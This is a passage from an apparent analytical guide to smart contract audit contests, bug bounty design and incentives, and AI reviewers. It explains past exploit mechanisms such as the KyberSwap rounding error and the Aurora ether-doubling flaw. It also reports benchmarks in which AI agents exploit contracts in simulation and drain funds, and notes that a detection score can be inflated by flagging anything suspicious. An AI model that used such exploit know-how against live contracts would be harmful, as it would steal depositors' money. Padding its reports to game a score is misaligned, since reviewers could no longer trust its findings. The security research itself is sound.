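Geer repeats advice from Vander Wiel and Votta, who simulated design reviews in 1993, to group flaws of similar difficulty and make a separate estimate for each group. This works only if more than one reviewer finds some of the flaws in each group, which is least likely for the hardest flaws. More elaborate statistics don't remove this difficulty. The method in *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (Dulce Rubio and Kennedy, 2024) allows for unequal chances of capture and some dependence between lists, but it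 still needs an assumption about the cases that some of the lists missed.

A high estimate is therefore a good reason to pay for another review. A low one is a weak reason to launch.

### Whether more reviewers keep finding more

Maillart and colleagues found that the number of bugs in a bounty program grew as the number of researchers to the power 1.10. By that rule, a program with twice as many researchers would have about 2.14 times as many bugs. The study compared different programs, so this doesn't mean that doubling the entrants in one contest would double its findings. A large company may attract more researchers and also have more bugs to find. The data also came from reward records, which leave out people who looked and found nothing.

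The study also found that each new program launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing program, which supports Tong's advice to ask what else will be running during a contest.

Consensys Diligence's *Diving deep into Audit Contests Analytics and Economics* used about three years of Code4rena reports to work out, for each contest, the smallest group of competitors who together had made all the findings. This group stayed about the same size while the number of people with credited findings almost doubled. With hindsight, a team could have paid far fewer people for the same findings, but it couldn't have known whom to choose. The calculation also covers only flaws that someone found. The seemingly redundant competitors supplied duplicate findings, which the team needs to estimate what the contest missed.

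Consensys Diligence also measured how much the ten highest-ranked competitors contributed alone, counting a High as nine points and a Medium as three. On average, findings made by one of these competitors alone accounted for 8.9% of a contest's points (95% interval 7.1% to 10.8%). This probably overestimates what a top competitor adds by signing up, because the published code skips contests in which that person found nothing and chooses the top ten from the same contests it then measures. Even so, the result suggests that a contest can miss serious findings when one strong reviewer doesn't take part.

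A controlled study has an advantage over contest data because the researchers know which flaws are there. In *Defying the Odds*, Andreina, Giesen and colleagues (2024) gave 35 developers a 320-line contract for the Solana blockchain, split into three files. They planted a different kind of flaw in each file: a missing check on who had signed a transaction, arithmetic that could overflow, and a call to a program that an attacker could choose. They asked for an ordinary code review and didn't mention security.

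None of the developers found every flaw, and only seven (20%) found any. Twenty-nine (83%) would have released at least one of the flawed files. Four people found the missing check, four found an arithmetic flaw and two found the unsafe call, so the group caught all three kinds of flaw. A smaller group could easily have missed one, since five developers picked at random from the 35 would have had a 73% chance of including neither person who found the unsafe call.

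These catch rates don't carry over to contests, where people know they are looking for security flaws and are paid more for finding them, whereas the developers in the study received a flat $50. Years of experience reviewing Solana contracts did not correlate with the number of flaws found, but only seven reviewers were successful, too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Past findings are probably a better guide to an entrant's ability than years of experience.

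### The KyberSwap theft

In 2023 a whitehat known as 100proof found a flaw in the first version of KyberSwap Elastic, an exchange made of smart contracts. The flaw let an attacker add double the deposit they had supplied. OpenZeppelin's *Top 10 Blockchain Hacking Techniques of 2023* credits the discovery with protecting more than $100 million. ChainSecurity audited a hardened version and found one high-severity and six low-severity issues, and the team deployed that version in May. On August 11 the team opened a bug bounty on Immunefi.

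Ten days later it began a contest on Sherlock. Participants had 16 days to read 2,760 lines of code, almost exactly the time Sherlock's guidance recommends. The prize pool was $52,000, and the lead reviewer's fee was another $21,000, according to Sherlock (2023). KyberSwap says that 207 people took part and submitted 116 reports, of which 113 were invalid. The other three described two medium-severity issues, one of which was reported twice. One issue concerned an outside library, and the other an attack that needed an impractical amount of computing power. With judging, the contest cost $78,200.

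On November 22, 2023, an attacker began draining the exchange's pools, and losses exceeded $48 million. BlockSec's *Yet Another Tragedy of Precision Loss* (2023) traces the theft to one rounding error. The exchange divided prices into steps called ticks, and each depositor chose a range of ticks within which the exchange could use their money. Whenever a trade moved the price past a tick, the contract had to update the amount of money available. According to a comment in the code, one quantity should have been rounded up so that the new price would round down, but the next line rounded the quantity down.

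The attacker chose a trade so precisely that the contract recorded a price past the next tick but treated the tick as not yet reached. The difference was about two parts in 10²². When the attacker traded back, the contract crossed the tick in the other direction and counted the same deposits twice, so it paid out too much.

The contest had covered this code. KyberSwap describes the contest as a review of the deployed contracts, and Zealynx's *Shadow Arena #021*, a training exercise based on the case, lists the flawed file in the scope and notes that nobody reported the error. Of the contest's two findings, one had one reporter and the other had two, so the Chao1 estimate of unseen flaws would have been 0.5, and the small-sample version would have been zero. Three valid reports are too few to support any estimate, even with 207 entrants.

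The code's history was a better warning, because the first version had also counted deposits twice in the same part of the design. A team in that position could have hired a specialist to check every rounding step in the price calculation, whatever the contest found.

### Missed flaws and later changes

KyberSwap is a clear case of a missed flaw because the contest reviewed the code that the attacker exploited. The 2023 theft from Euler, a lending protocol, is harder to classify. An attacker took $197 million through a function that let users give away their deposits but didn't check that they could still cover their loans. An upgrade called eIP-14 had introduced the vulnerable code (OpenZeppelin, 2023).

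Euler had six auditors, according to Rekt's *Euler Finance*. The function containing the flaw was never in scope for one of them, Omniscia, so its audits didn't miss it. Sherlock reviewed the upgrade and missed the flaw. The code then stayed in use for eight months despite a $1 million bounty, as CryptoPotato reports. Sherlock accepted responsibility and agreed to pay $4.5 million, according to The Block's *Crypto auditor Sherlock to pay out $4.5 million to Euler Finance* (2023). That was about 2% of the amount taken. Sherlock's review predated its public contests, so Euler should be counted as an exploit after an audit, not after a contest.

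A protocol can become vulnerable without any change to its code. The protocol Kelp lost $292 million in a 2026 theft. LayerZero, which supplied the transfer system, says Kelp had switched from requiring two independent verifiers to approve a transfer to requiring only one. Kelp says LayerZero approved the setting, according to The Defiant's report on the theft. Runtime Verification points out that the weakness wasn't in any code that a smart contract audit would read.

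After a theft, the team should also search the rejected and low-graded reports for the flaw. If someone described it and the judge or the team dismissed the report, as in the invented lending contract, more reviewers wouldn't have helped.

### Why there is no reliable exploit rate

Customers would like to know how often thieves exploit code that has been through a contest, but nobody appears to have published a sound figure. There is plenty of data on what contests find. *On the Shoulders of Giants* (Zhang, Gao et al., 2026) collected 7,711 findings from 388 Code4rena reports, and *Understanding Inconsistent State Update Vulnerabilities in Smart Contracts* (Li, Chen et al., 2025) counted 1,361 Highs in 352 contests, almost four per contest. These collections don't record what happened to the contracts afterwards.

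To calculate the rate of thefts after contests, a researcher would have to match each contest to the code that the team deployed. Suppose 100 contests were followed by three thefts, a raw rate of 3%. If 30 projects never launched and 20 changed the relevant code, only 50 contests count. If one of the thefts exploited changed code, the rate is two in 50, or 4%. The researcher would also need to know how long each contract was in use and how much money it held, since few thieves will study a contract that is nearly empty.

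Thefts also undercount missed flaws. They exclude the flaw in KyberSwap's first version, for example, because 100proof, a whitehat, found it before a thief did. Scaling up from contest findings isn't reliable either, because contests and exploits can involve different mixes of bugs. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study of bugs in which a contract updates one record but not a related one. These made up 18% of the bugs in Code4rena contests and 11% of real exploits. Contests may be better at catching them, or thieves may find them less profitable.

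Many losses are unrelated to the code under review. In a summary accompanying *The Euler Finance Hack Explained*, the security company Hacken counted 67 incidents and $764 million in losses in the second quarter of 2026, and attributed 88% to operational failures.

A team can still keep its own record of what a contest missed. Whenever someone reports a valid flaw in deployed code, the team can check whether the contest covered that version and whether anyone reported the flaw during the contest. A bug bounty can reveal such flaws before a thief exploits them, if its terms are good enough to keep people looking.

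## Setting the size and terms of a bug bounty

A bounty has to keep people looking for flaws for as long as the contract holds money, whereas a contest needs its reviewers for only a few weeks. Anyone who finds a flaw can report it or exploit it. The team influences whether people look, and whether they report what they find, through the size of the reward and the rules for paying it.

### The terms on Immunefi

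A team that opens a bounty on Immunefi lists the assets in scope, usually the addresses of its deployed contracts, and the kinds of harm it will pay for. A severity table sets a reward for each kind. Stealing deposits or freezing them permanently is normally Critical, and freezing them temporarily is High. Wasting other users' fees is usually Medium, and failing to deliver promised returns without losing anyone's money is Low. Some teams also pay for a listed harm in a contract they forgot to list, which protects them against gaps in their inventory.

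A report of a serious flaw needs a working proof of concept. The finder has to run it on a private copy of the blockchain, because a trial on the real contract could lose money or show a thief how the attack works. Immunefi sells triage as a service, and Conduit's *Immunefi* lists three tiers of it. Some programs also limit submissions or ask for a deposit to discourage junk reports.

The usual reward for a Critical flaw in a smart contract is 10% of the funds at risk, with a minimum and a cap. In a 2024 statement carried by CoinChapter, Immunefi claims it was the first to scale rewards with severity and the money at stake. Suppose the lending team offers 10%, with a minimum of $50,000 and a cap of $500,000. While the pool holds $200,000, 10% is $20,000, so the team would pay the $50,000 minimum. Once the pool holds 100 bitcoin-backed tokens worth $10 million, 10% is $1 million, but the cap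 limits the reward to $500,000, or 5% of the pool.

A percentage-based reward also gives a finder a reason to delay reporting. If deposits double every three months, so does the reward until it reaches the cap. But someone else may report the flaw first, and a high minimum reward makes waiting less attractive.

"Funds at risk" can be calculated in different ways. Emptying the pool through the rounding flaw takes about 556 transactions of $18,000 each. The finder will count the whole $10 million. The team may reply that it would notice the theft and pause the contract after ten transactions, so only $180,000 was at risk. Some programs count only the first attack if the team can pause the contract, which leaves $18,000. The finder would get $500,000 by the first method and the $50,000 minimum by either of the others. The team should therefore publish its method with a worked example and state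 which day's prices it will use.

Other disputes concern whether the team already knew about the flaw, whether an attack that needs an administrator's help counts, and who reported first. In *Enter the Hydra*, Breidenbach, Daian and colleagues (2018) describe the underlying problem as one of fair exchange. A team doesn't want to pay for a flaw it hasn't seen, but once the finder explains it, the team can repair it and refuse to pay. Immunefi mediates and can remove a team from the platform, but the team usually still holds the money. A team can make its promise more believable by depositing the reward in advance where finders can see it.

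### What Immunefi has paid

By June 2026, researchers had earned more than $140 million through Immunefi, according to The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* (2026). In the first half of that year they earned about $13.45 million for 837 valid bugs, an average of roughly $16,000. They earned another $2.32 million in July, according to The Block's *Crypto lost $110 million to hacks in July* (2026). Immunefi lists more than 650 protocols and 92,000 registered researchers. Fewer than 1% of those researchers can have been paid for a bug in that half-year, though many of the others are probably inactive.

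When total bounty payouts reached about $100 million in 2024, 641 Critical reports accounted for 87.8% of the money, according to The Block's breakdown. Critical reports earned an average of $138,000, compared with about $13,000 for High reports. The Wormhole and Aurora rewards, which came to $16 million, inflate the Critical average. Without them, it was about $113,000.

Immunefi also says it has helped prevent more than $25 billion in losses. This is well above the roughly $15 billion lost to exploits in total by October 2025. Immunefi presumably assumes that a thief would otherwise have found each flaw and taken everything within reach.

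According to Immunefi, 61.4% of bounty programs that have run for at least a year have paid for a critical-severity bug, as have 93.9% of those at least five years old. The older group may not be representative, because its programs all date from the platform's early days and it excludes teams that gave up or went out of business. Even so, a team shouldn't budget as if it will never pay the top reward.

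Balancer lost money to a rounding error despite having had eleven audits and run a bug bounty. Immunefi's *Where 92% of Web3's Critical Bugs Are Reported* cites the audits as an argument for a standing bounty. But Immunefi's *Research*, an index of its past cases, includes three reviews from 2022 and 2023 of flaws that whitehats had reported in Balancer, one of them a different rounding error.

### The Wormhole and Aurora rewards

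The $10 million bounty for a flaw in Wormhole is among the largest Immunefi has announced. Wormhole is a bridge, a service that locks tokens on one blockchain and issues matching tokens on another. Its core contract on Ethereum checked the messages that released locked tokens. Like many upgradable contracts, it had a permanent front part and a replaceable logic part.

After an update, Wormhole left its new logic contract uninitialized, so it had no guardians to approve its operations. Anyone could have initialized it, named themselves guardian and ordered it to run code that destroyed it. The proxy contract would then have pointed to an empty address, permanently locking more than $700 million in tokens.

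A whitehat known as satya0x reported this flaw on February 24, 2022, three weeks after a thief used a different one to take about $320 million from Wormhole. The team fixed the reported flaw the same day, no user lost money, and satya0x received the full $10 million, less than 1.5% of the funds at risk. An attacker could have used the flaw to destroy access to the tokens or demand a ransom, but not to take them, so the damage to users would have been far greater than the gain to the attacker.

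In Aurora's case, the attacker could have kept the money. Aurora is a network that runs Ethereum-style contracts on top of another blockchain, NEAR. To move ether, Ethereum's currency, from Aurora to NEAR, users sent it to a built-in contract, which released the same amount on NEAR. The flaw involved a type of call that lets one contract run another's code as if it were its own. When an attacker's contract called the built-in contract this way, the code registered ether as attached to the call and released the same amount on NEAR, but the original ether never left the attacker's contract.

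The attacker could then bring the released ether back and repeat the trick, doubling the balance each time. An attacker who started with one ether could have claimed all of the roughly 70,000 ether in Aurora, worth more than $200 million, in 17 rounds. A whitehat called pwning.eth reported the flaw in April 2022. The team fixed it before anyone used it and paid $6 million, about 3% of the value at risk.

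### The finder's choice

A finder who cared only about money would report a bug if the bounty times the chance of being paid exceeded the expected gain from exploiting it. That gain is the loot times the chance of keeping it, minus the legal risk, which can be expressed as the chance of prosecution times the amount the finder would pay to avoid prosecution.

Take the lending pool with $10 million at risk and a 10% bounty with no cap. If finders think they have an 80% chance of being paid, the report is worth $800,000 to each of them. Suppose each would give $5 million to avoid prosecution. Three invented finders might still reach different conclusions:

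| Finder | Chance of keeping the loot | Chance of prosecution | Value of exploiting | Smallest bounty that makes reporting pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor working under their own name | 5% | 50% | −$2.0 million | None needed |
| Careful amateur | 20% | 30% | $0.5 million | $625,000 (6%) |
| Professional thief beyond the reach of the courts | 60% | 2% | $5.9 million | $7.4 million (74%) |

The 10% bounty is enough to persuade the auditor and the amateur to report the bug, but the professional thief would need 74%. Paying that much for every report would waste money if most finders are like the auditor. The team can do better by changing the other terms. If it could reliably pause the contract after losing $180,000, exploiting the bug would be worth only $8,000 to the thief, less than the $50,000 minimum he would probably receive for reporting it.

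A cap has the opposite effect as the protocol grows. Suppose the pool reaches $100 million and the amateur's chance of keeping the loot falls to 5%, because such a large sum is harder to hide. The exploit is then worth $3.5 million. A 10% reward would be worth $8 million after allowing for the risk of nonpayment, but a $1 million cap reduces that to $800,000. The team should review the cap whenever deposits rise sharply.

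The chance of being paid can be as important as the posted amount. Raising that chance from 80% to 95% increases a finder's expected payment as much as raising a $1 million bounty to about $1.19 million. Finders sometimes go unpaid because someone else has already reported the flaw. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) examined years of security reports on two web browsers and found that 15% of valid reports for Chromium and 21% for Firefox were duplicates. The longer a team takes to repair a flaw, the more time a second person has to find it and earn nothing. Flaws in released versions of Chromium took an average of 81 days to patch.

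Reporting a flaw can also carry legal risk. In a HackerOne survey of 1,698 leading researchers, nearly a quarter had held back a flaw because the company had no disclosure policy and they feared liability (Sridhar and Ng, 2021, *Hacking for good*). A promise not to sue people who follow the rules is therefore worth including in the terms, though it doesn't bind prosecutors.

Finders don't seem to reason purely in this way. For pwning.eth, a 3% chance of getting away with $200 million would have matched the $6 million reward, ignoring legal risk. Many people wouldn't steal at any price, and a public report builds a reputation that leads to paid work. But temptation may have some effect. Sridhar and Ng found that financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies in their general category, when the median program received four. This fits a suggestion by Alex Stamos,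 formerly Facebook's security chief, that hackers report less where a flaw is easy to turn into money. Better security at financial companies could also explain the difference, and Sridhar and Ng treat the estimate as statistically weak.

Selling the flaw is a third option. Breidenbach and colleagues cite estimates that serious flaws in ordinary software can sell on gray markets for 10 to 100 times the bounty. Apple's top reward at the time was $200,000, while a broker reportedly offered $1.5 million for some ways of breaking into an iPhone.

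### Hydra: making a single flaw hard to exploit

One flaw is often enough to empty a pool, so a bounty has to compete with the pool's full value. Hydra, a design Breidenbach and colleagues proposed in 2018, makes a single flaw much less useful to a thief.

Several programmers independently write versions of the same contract, called heads, ideally in different programming languages. A coordinating contract holds all the money and passes each transaction to every head. If the heads' outputs match, the coordinating contract carries out the result. If they differ, it cancels the transaction, pays a bounty to the person who triggered the mismatch, and stops. An emergency procedure then returns the money to its owners.

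Suppose the lending contract has three heads, and two round withdrawals down while the third rounds up. A thief with a recorded deposit of 0.001 of a bitcoin-backed token, worth $100, withdraws 0.0009. All three heads approve the $90 payment, but the third now records a balance of zero, while the other two still record $100. When the thief tries again, the third head rejects the withdrawal and the others approve it, so the contract stops and pays the bounty, and the thief has withdrawn only $90 of their own $100.

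The size of the bounty depends on how hard it is to break every head at once. Suppose someone has found a flaw in one head. They can report it and earn the bounty B immediately. To take the contract's balance V instead, they must find an attack that breaks all the heads in the same way before anyone else claims the bounty. Let g be the "exploit gap", which is how many times more likely an attempted attack is to break at least one head than to break them all. Let α be the honest searchers' combined speed divided by the thief's.

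In the model, discoveries come at random but at steady average rates. If the thief tests attacks at a rate of 1, full exploits arrive at a rate of 1/g and honest claims at a rate of α. The thief therefore wins the race with probability (1/g)/(α + 1/g), or 1/(αg + 1). Reporting pays more on average if

B > V/(αg + 1).

For a contract holding $10 million, the bounty has to exceed these amounts:

| Exploit gap | Honest searchers as fast as the thief | Thief ten times faster |
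|---|---|---|
| 4,400 | $2,272 | $22,676 |
| 100 | $99,010 | $909,091 |
| 10 | $909,091 | $5,000,000 |

Breidenbach and colleagues calculated the figure of 4,400 as an average for groups of three programs in an older NASA experiment. With a gap that large, a bounty thousands of times smaller than the balance could be enough. But the NASA programs weren't smart contracts, and the researchers left measuring how often contract versions fail together to later work.

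The calculation also assumes that a thief who waits might lose the bounty, which may not be true on a blockchain. A claim first enters the mempool, the public waiting area for transactions not yet included in a block. A thief who already knows about the flaw can watch for someone else's claim there and front-run it, getting their own claim executed first. The thief then loses nothing by waiting, because they collect either the full balance or the bounty.

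Hydra addresses this by disguising the claim. The finder first sends a deposit to what looks like an ordinary new address, and only later reveals that the payment was a claim. A thief who sees the reveal is too late to make an earlier claim, unless the thief has been making hidden claims all along. In the paper's example, the bounty is $100,000, the contest between finder and thief lasts a week, and each claim has to be revealed within about 25 minutes. The thief would need about 400 deposits to cover the whole week. At $278 each, these would cost about $111,000, more than the bounty.

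The paper describes a working version, for which three of its authors each wrote a token contract in a different language. They put the combined contract on Ethereum with a $3,000 bounty. While testing it and a simple betting game, they found several bugs in each implementation but none that affected all three. Their tool could handle 76% of the distinct contracts in use on Ethereum over two months.

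### Where Hydra fails

Hydra can't detect a mistake that all the heads share. If the specification for the lending contract tells every programmer to round withdrawals down, the heads will agree each time the thief takes another $90. Hydra would also miss the forged price in the Hydration theft if every head relies on the same source of prices. A bug in a library that all the heads call can likewise affect them all at once.

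Independent programmers also tend to make the same mistakes on difficult parts of a problem. This was the main criticism of an older method that ran several versions of a program and followed the majority. Hydra does better by requiring all the versions to agree. In the NASA data, three programs failed together at least 75 times less often than a single program did. But the gap is likely to be smallest for subtle flaws, which audits and contests also tend to miss.

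Breidenbach and colleagues reviewed nine well-known contract failures and judged that Hydra would probably have prevented six. They expected it to help only partly with two failures of the Parity wallet and not at all with the smallest case. The two Parity failures affected $480 million of the $632 million involved in all nine, so the six that Hydra would probably have prevented account for less than a quarter of the total value.

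The design also gives up availability for safety. Any disagreement stops the contract, even if no one could have profited from it. That may be acceptable for a token, but a lending protocol that stops during a market crash can leave borrowers unable to repay or add collateral. The emergency procedure has no second version to check it, so a flaw there could lose everything Hydra had saved. The team must also pay for several implementations, and users pay to run them all. For contracts that store a lot of data, the running cost rises almost in proportion to the number of heads.

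A team could still use the idea without running several versions on the blockchain. Breidenbach and colleagues found it much simpler to test the betting game by comparing the versions on random inputs than by writing a standard set of tests. To make the versions compatible, they also had to write a detailed specification, which exposed gaps in the original design.

### Google's reward increase

All of this concerns people who have already found a flaw, but a bounty also has to give people a reason to look for one. The best evidence on this comes from ordinary software. In July 2024 Google raised the rewards in its main bounty program, which had barely changed since 2013. The top posted reward rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least important products stayed much the same.

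Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, studied 957 distinct bugs that 487 researchers reported between January 2023 and December 2024. When the average reward per bug rose 177%, from $1,507 to $4,175, the number of bugs reported each month rose about 37%, from about 35 to 48.

Elasticity is the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the reward. For all bugs it was 37/177, or about 0.21, so doubling the reward would go with roughly 20% more bugs. The response was very different for the most valuable ones:

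| Type of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| Top-tier (the most sensitive products) | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |
| High-merit (exceptional reports) | 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| High-severity or worse | 9.9 | 15.3 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |

The monthly figures for top-tier bugs, derived from proportions that Wang and colleagues give, correspond to about six bugs in the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after it. With so few bugs before the increase, a handful more or fewer would change the elasticity greatly, so its interval is wide. The direction of the effect is fairly clear, but a team shouldn't expect a 10% increase in its top reward to bring 72% more top-tier bugs.

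A small group of newcomers found more bugs in their first six months than earlier newcomers had, and experienced participants found more of the top-tier bugs, but Google didn't attract more new researchers each month. Wang and colleagues suggest that many participants report bugs they come across by chance, whatever the reward, while professionals work where the pay justifies the effort.

### What the Google data can show

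A simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the new rewards from the effects of anything else that changed in 2024. Wang and colleagues therefore also fitted one trend to the months before July and another to the months after, then measured the jump between them. If nothing else changed suddenly in July, the jump estimates the effect of the rewards.

The estimated jump for top-tier bugs was 2.3 a month, which would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.028). For all bugs it was 10 a month, but the interval ran from a fall of 8 to a rise of 28. The method may also miss a real effect, because a serious bug can take months to find and researchers who started looking in July might not have reported anything until autumn.

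Two Google programs that kept their old reward tables had no significant change in any type of bug, but their average payment per bug still rose by 76%. The average therefore depends on which bugs people report as well as on the posted rewards. Part of the 177% rise in the main program may reflect better bugs rather than higher rewards for the same bugs, which makes the elasticities less precise than they appear.

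The 37% overall increase is the least certain result. Google opened a separate program for its Cloud products in October 2024 and publicized it separately, but Wang and colleagues combined the data from both programs. When they removed all Cloud bugs, the overall increase disappeared, although the increases in top-tier and high-merit bugs remained. A large grant drew some of the best researchers away from the main program in December 2024, which may explain part of the difference.

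Some of the productive newcomers may have moved from other companies' programs. If so, part of Google's gain was a loss to its competitors, and raising rewards would have less effect if every company did it at once. Top-tier and high-merit bugs also seemed to decline in late 2025. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first wave may have used up the easier bugs, though by then AI tools and reward increases elsewhere had made comparisons difficult.

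### The lower estimate from HackerOne

Sridhar and Ng had earlier used HackerOne's records to estimate that the elasticity of valid reports with respect to bounty size was only 0.1 to 0.2. HackerOne, where Ng worked, gave them access to private programs as well as public ones. Their data included more than 3,800 monthly observations of programs between August 2014 and January 2020, covering over 50,000 valid reports. In their main model, a program that paid twice as much received about half a report more each month, while the median program received four reports a month.

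They concluded that hackers are motivated largely by things other than money, so a company with a small budget can still benefit from a bounty. Intel has since put this to a harder test by removing cash rewards from its program altogether, Cimpanu (2026) reported in *Risky Bulletin* in September. Microsoft, by contrast, paid a record $20 million to 562 researchers, according to *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million* (Abdullahi, 2026).

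The HackerOne result is less firm than its statistical methods suggest. Sridhar and Ng used outside events and past data to correct for two-way effects between the number of reports and both the arrival of new programs and the time taken to fix bugs, but they made no such correction for bounty size. A company may raise its bounties because it receives few reports, which would make higher bounties look less effective than they are. Sridhar and Ng also had no measure of bug severity, and they say the true elasticity is probably higher.

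The two studies conflict less than they appear to from their headline figures. Google's elasticity for all bugs, 0.21, is close to the top of the HackerOne range. Wang and colleagues find a large response only when they look at top-tier and high-merit bugs separately, which Sridhar and Ng couldn't do with the HackerOne data. HackerOne's program managers told Sridhar and Ng that beginners care least about price and the best hackers, who have other offers, care more.

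For a smart contract team, this is a reason to raise the reward for Critical flaws before the others. One more report of a minor flaw is worth little, and someone has to triage it. The team may also need to raise the top reward over time. On HackerOne, programs at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than those at the 25th. But neither study covers smart contracts or counts the people who found a flaw and sold or exploited it.

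### Planting a flaw to attract reviewers

After several audits and a contest, a researcher may reasonably suspect that there is nothing left to find. Suppose reading the lending contract takes $2,000 worth of time, and the researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a serious flaw remains and a 10% chance of finding it if it does. A $50,000 reward then has an expected value of 0.2 × 0.1 × $50,000 = $1,000, so the researcher works on something else. The team would have to offer $100,000 for the researcher to break even on average.

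*Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) proposes planting an artificial flaw and rewarding researchers who find it, in addition to rewarding them for real flaws. The team could set aside $47,000 for a real flaw and $3,000 for an artificial one that the researcher has a 50% chance of finding. The researcher can now expect to earn $940 + $1,500 = $2,440 from searching, which is more than the search costs. The team expects to pay out a little more than it would with the $100,000 reward, but it sets aside only half as much.

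In one model of bug bounties, each researcher knows their own cost of searching and takes part only if the expected reward is higher. The team running the bounty can raise that expected reward by planting a flaw for researchers to find. Because this is the planted flaw's only purpose, one is enough, and an easy flaw costs the team less than a mixture of easy and hard ones. Planting helps most when the team has a small budget, places a high value on finding real flaws and has good reason to think some remain.

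In the model, searching is a single decision, and anyone who pays the cost of searching has a fixed chance of finding each flaw, real or artificial. In practice, someone could look only for the easy planted flaw, collect $3,000 and stop. Planting the flaw deep in the code that most needs reading would reduce this problem, but would also make the flaw harder to find and so less attractive.

A team can't plant a working exploit in a contract that holds other people's money, but it could put the flaw in a test copy, or plant an error that breaks a stated rule without endangering any funds. The terms should say that planted flaws may exist and how much the team pays for them, or a finder who expected $500,000 will feel cheated. Planted flaws would also help the team judge how closely people are reading the code. If nobody reports one of moderate difficulty in six months, the lack of other reports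 is poor evidence that the contract is sound.

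## Using AI reviewers and filtering AI-written reports

In the last example, a researcher needed $2,000 worth of time to read the lending contract. An AI agent, a language model that can run tools and work through many steps by itself, can attempt the same job for about a dollar. Xiao, Killian and colleagues ran one on 2,849 contracts in October 2025 for an average of $1.22 each.

Reports have also become easy to write, but checking them is still slow. Elastic, a software company with a bounty on HackerOne, says a senior engineer typically needs 30 to 60 minutes to check one. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) describes a bounty program for WordPress software in which researchers said they had used AI for 16% of reports in late November 2025 and for about 66% a few months later. Some of those reports describe real flaws, but the team can only find out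 which ones by having an engineer check them.

### EVMbench

In February 2026, OpenAI and Paradigm, a crypto investment firm, released EVMbench, a set of 120 smart contract flaws for testing AI agents. Most of the flaws come from Code4rena contests, and a few come from security reviews of Tempo, a blockchain for payments. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes three tasks. In detection, the agent reads the code and writes a report, which is scored on the proportion of the listed flaws it contains. In patching, the agent must remove a flaw without breaking the contract's normal behavior. In exploitation, it attacks the contract on a private blockchain, and a program checks whether the money has moved. Cantina, a bounty platform, counts 120 flaws in the detection task, 45 in patching and 24 in exploitation.

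In the first results from a benchmark of smart contract vulnerabilities, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 detected 45.6% of the flaws, while OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex patched 41.5% and exploited 72%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. GPT-5, which is about six months older, exploited 33.3%. Agents did best when their goal was to keep draining funds until the contract was empty. When the task was to detect flaws, some stopped after finding one.

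The detection score has no penalty for false alarms, so an agent could raise it by reporting anything that looks slightly suspicious. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't reliably tell whether an extra finding is a false alarm or a real flaw that the human reviewers missed, a difference that matters a great deal to a team that has to read the reports.

OpenZeppelin (2026), which sells audits and so has an interest in the answer, raised two further objections. Most of the contest reports were public before the models finished training, so a high score may partly reflect memorization. And at least four of the flaws graded High, all from the Tempo scenarios, can't be exploited. In one, an attacker supposedly cancels an order twice to get two refunds, but the first cancellation erases the order's owner, so the contract rejects the second. An agent that correctly ignored all four would lose about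 three percentage points, which could change its rank but doesn't explain why the best agent missed more than half of the flaws.

*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) repeated the test in late February and early March 2026 with 26 combinations of model, settings and scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). The best result, 47.5%, was close to the original, but the rankings changed a lot. Switching the scaffold alone moved a model's score by up to five points. Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools came second on the contest flaws and last on a separate set of recent thefts. Peng, Wu and Zhou ran most combinations only once, so some of these changes are probably due to chance. A team therefore has little reason to choose a reviewer by its place in such a ranking.

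The missed flaws are more informative than the rankings. All 26 combinations missed a flaw in the Abracadabra project, where the code rounded down when it should have rounded up, the same kind of mistake as in the invented lending contract. They also missed both flaws in a wallet project called Sequence, and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the affected code as secure. A customer should read "secure" in an AI report as "no flaw was found", however confident the wording.

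### From finding flaws to stealing money

To rule out memorization, Peng and colleagues also collected 22 thefts that took place after every tested model's release. The best agent detected the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases that the researchers could grade. Nearly all agents caught six of the flaws, all simple errors within a single function, and no agent caught four others. When five agents then tried to carry out the thefts, with six hours per case, none of the 110 attempts made a profit. The agents mostly ran out of time reading code or gave up after several failed transactions. Peng and colleagues concluded that exploiting real contracts was still a serious obstacle, contrary to what EVMbench had suggested.

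Results on SCONE-bench are very different. Xiao and colleagues built it from 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent gets a copy of the blockchain from before the theft, the contract's code and balances, a million units of the network's currency, and an hour. It succeeds if it gains at least 0.1 units. Ten models, each with eight attempts per contract, together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts in simulation, taking $550.1 million.

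Many of those thefts were in the models' training data. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 13 of the 20 contracts that thieves had robbed after the training data ended, taking $3.7 million. Two contracts accounted for 92% of the money that all the models together took from this group, so the dollar totals depend more on which contracts held the most money than on how many an agent can break.

The 2,849 contracts scanned at $1.22 each were a harder test, because nobody knew of any flaws in them. Two agents each found two new flaws, together worth $3,694. Scanning all the contracts with the cheaper agent cost $3,476, which leaves a profit of $218. One flaw was that a function for estimating rewards credited the caller with extra tokens every time it ran. The other let anyone collect fees if a token's creator hadn't named a recipient. Xiao and colleagues couldn't reach the developer of the second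 contract, and four days after the agent's discovery a thief used the flaw to take about $1,000.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic in May, reports the newest SCONE-bench scores. The tests used 12 thefts reported after January 1, 2026, later than any tested model's training data. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected users, exploited all 12, for $35 million. The next-best model took about $20 million.

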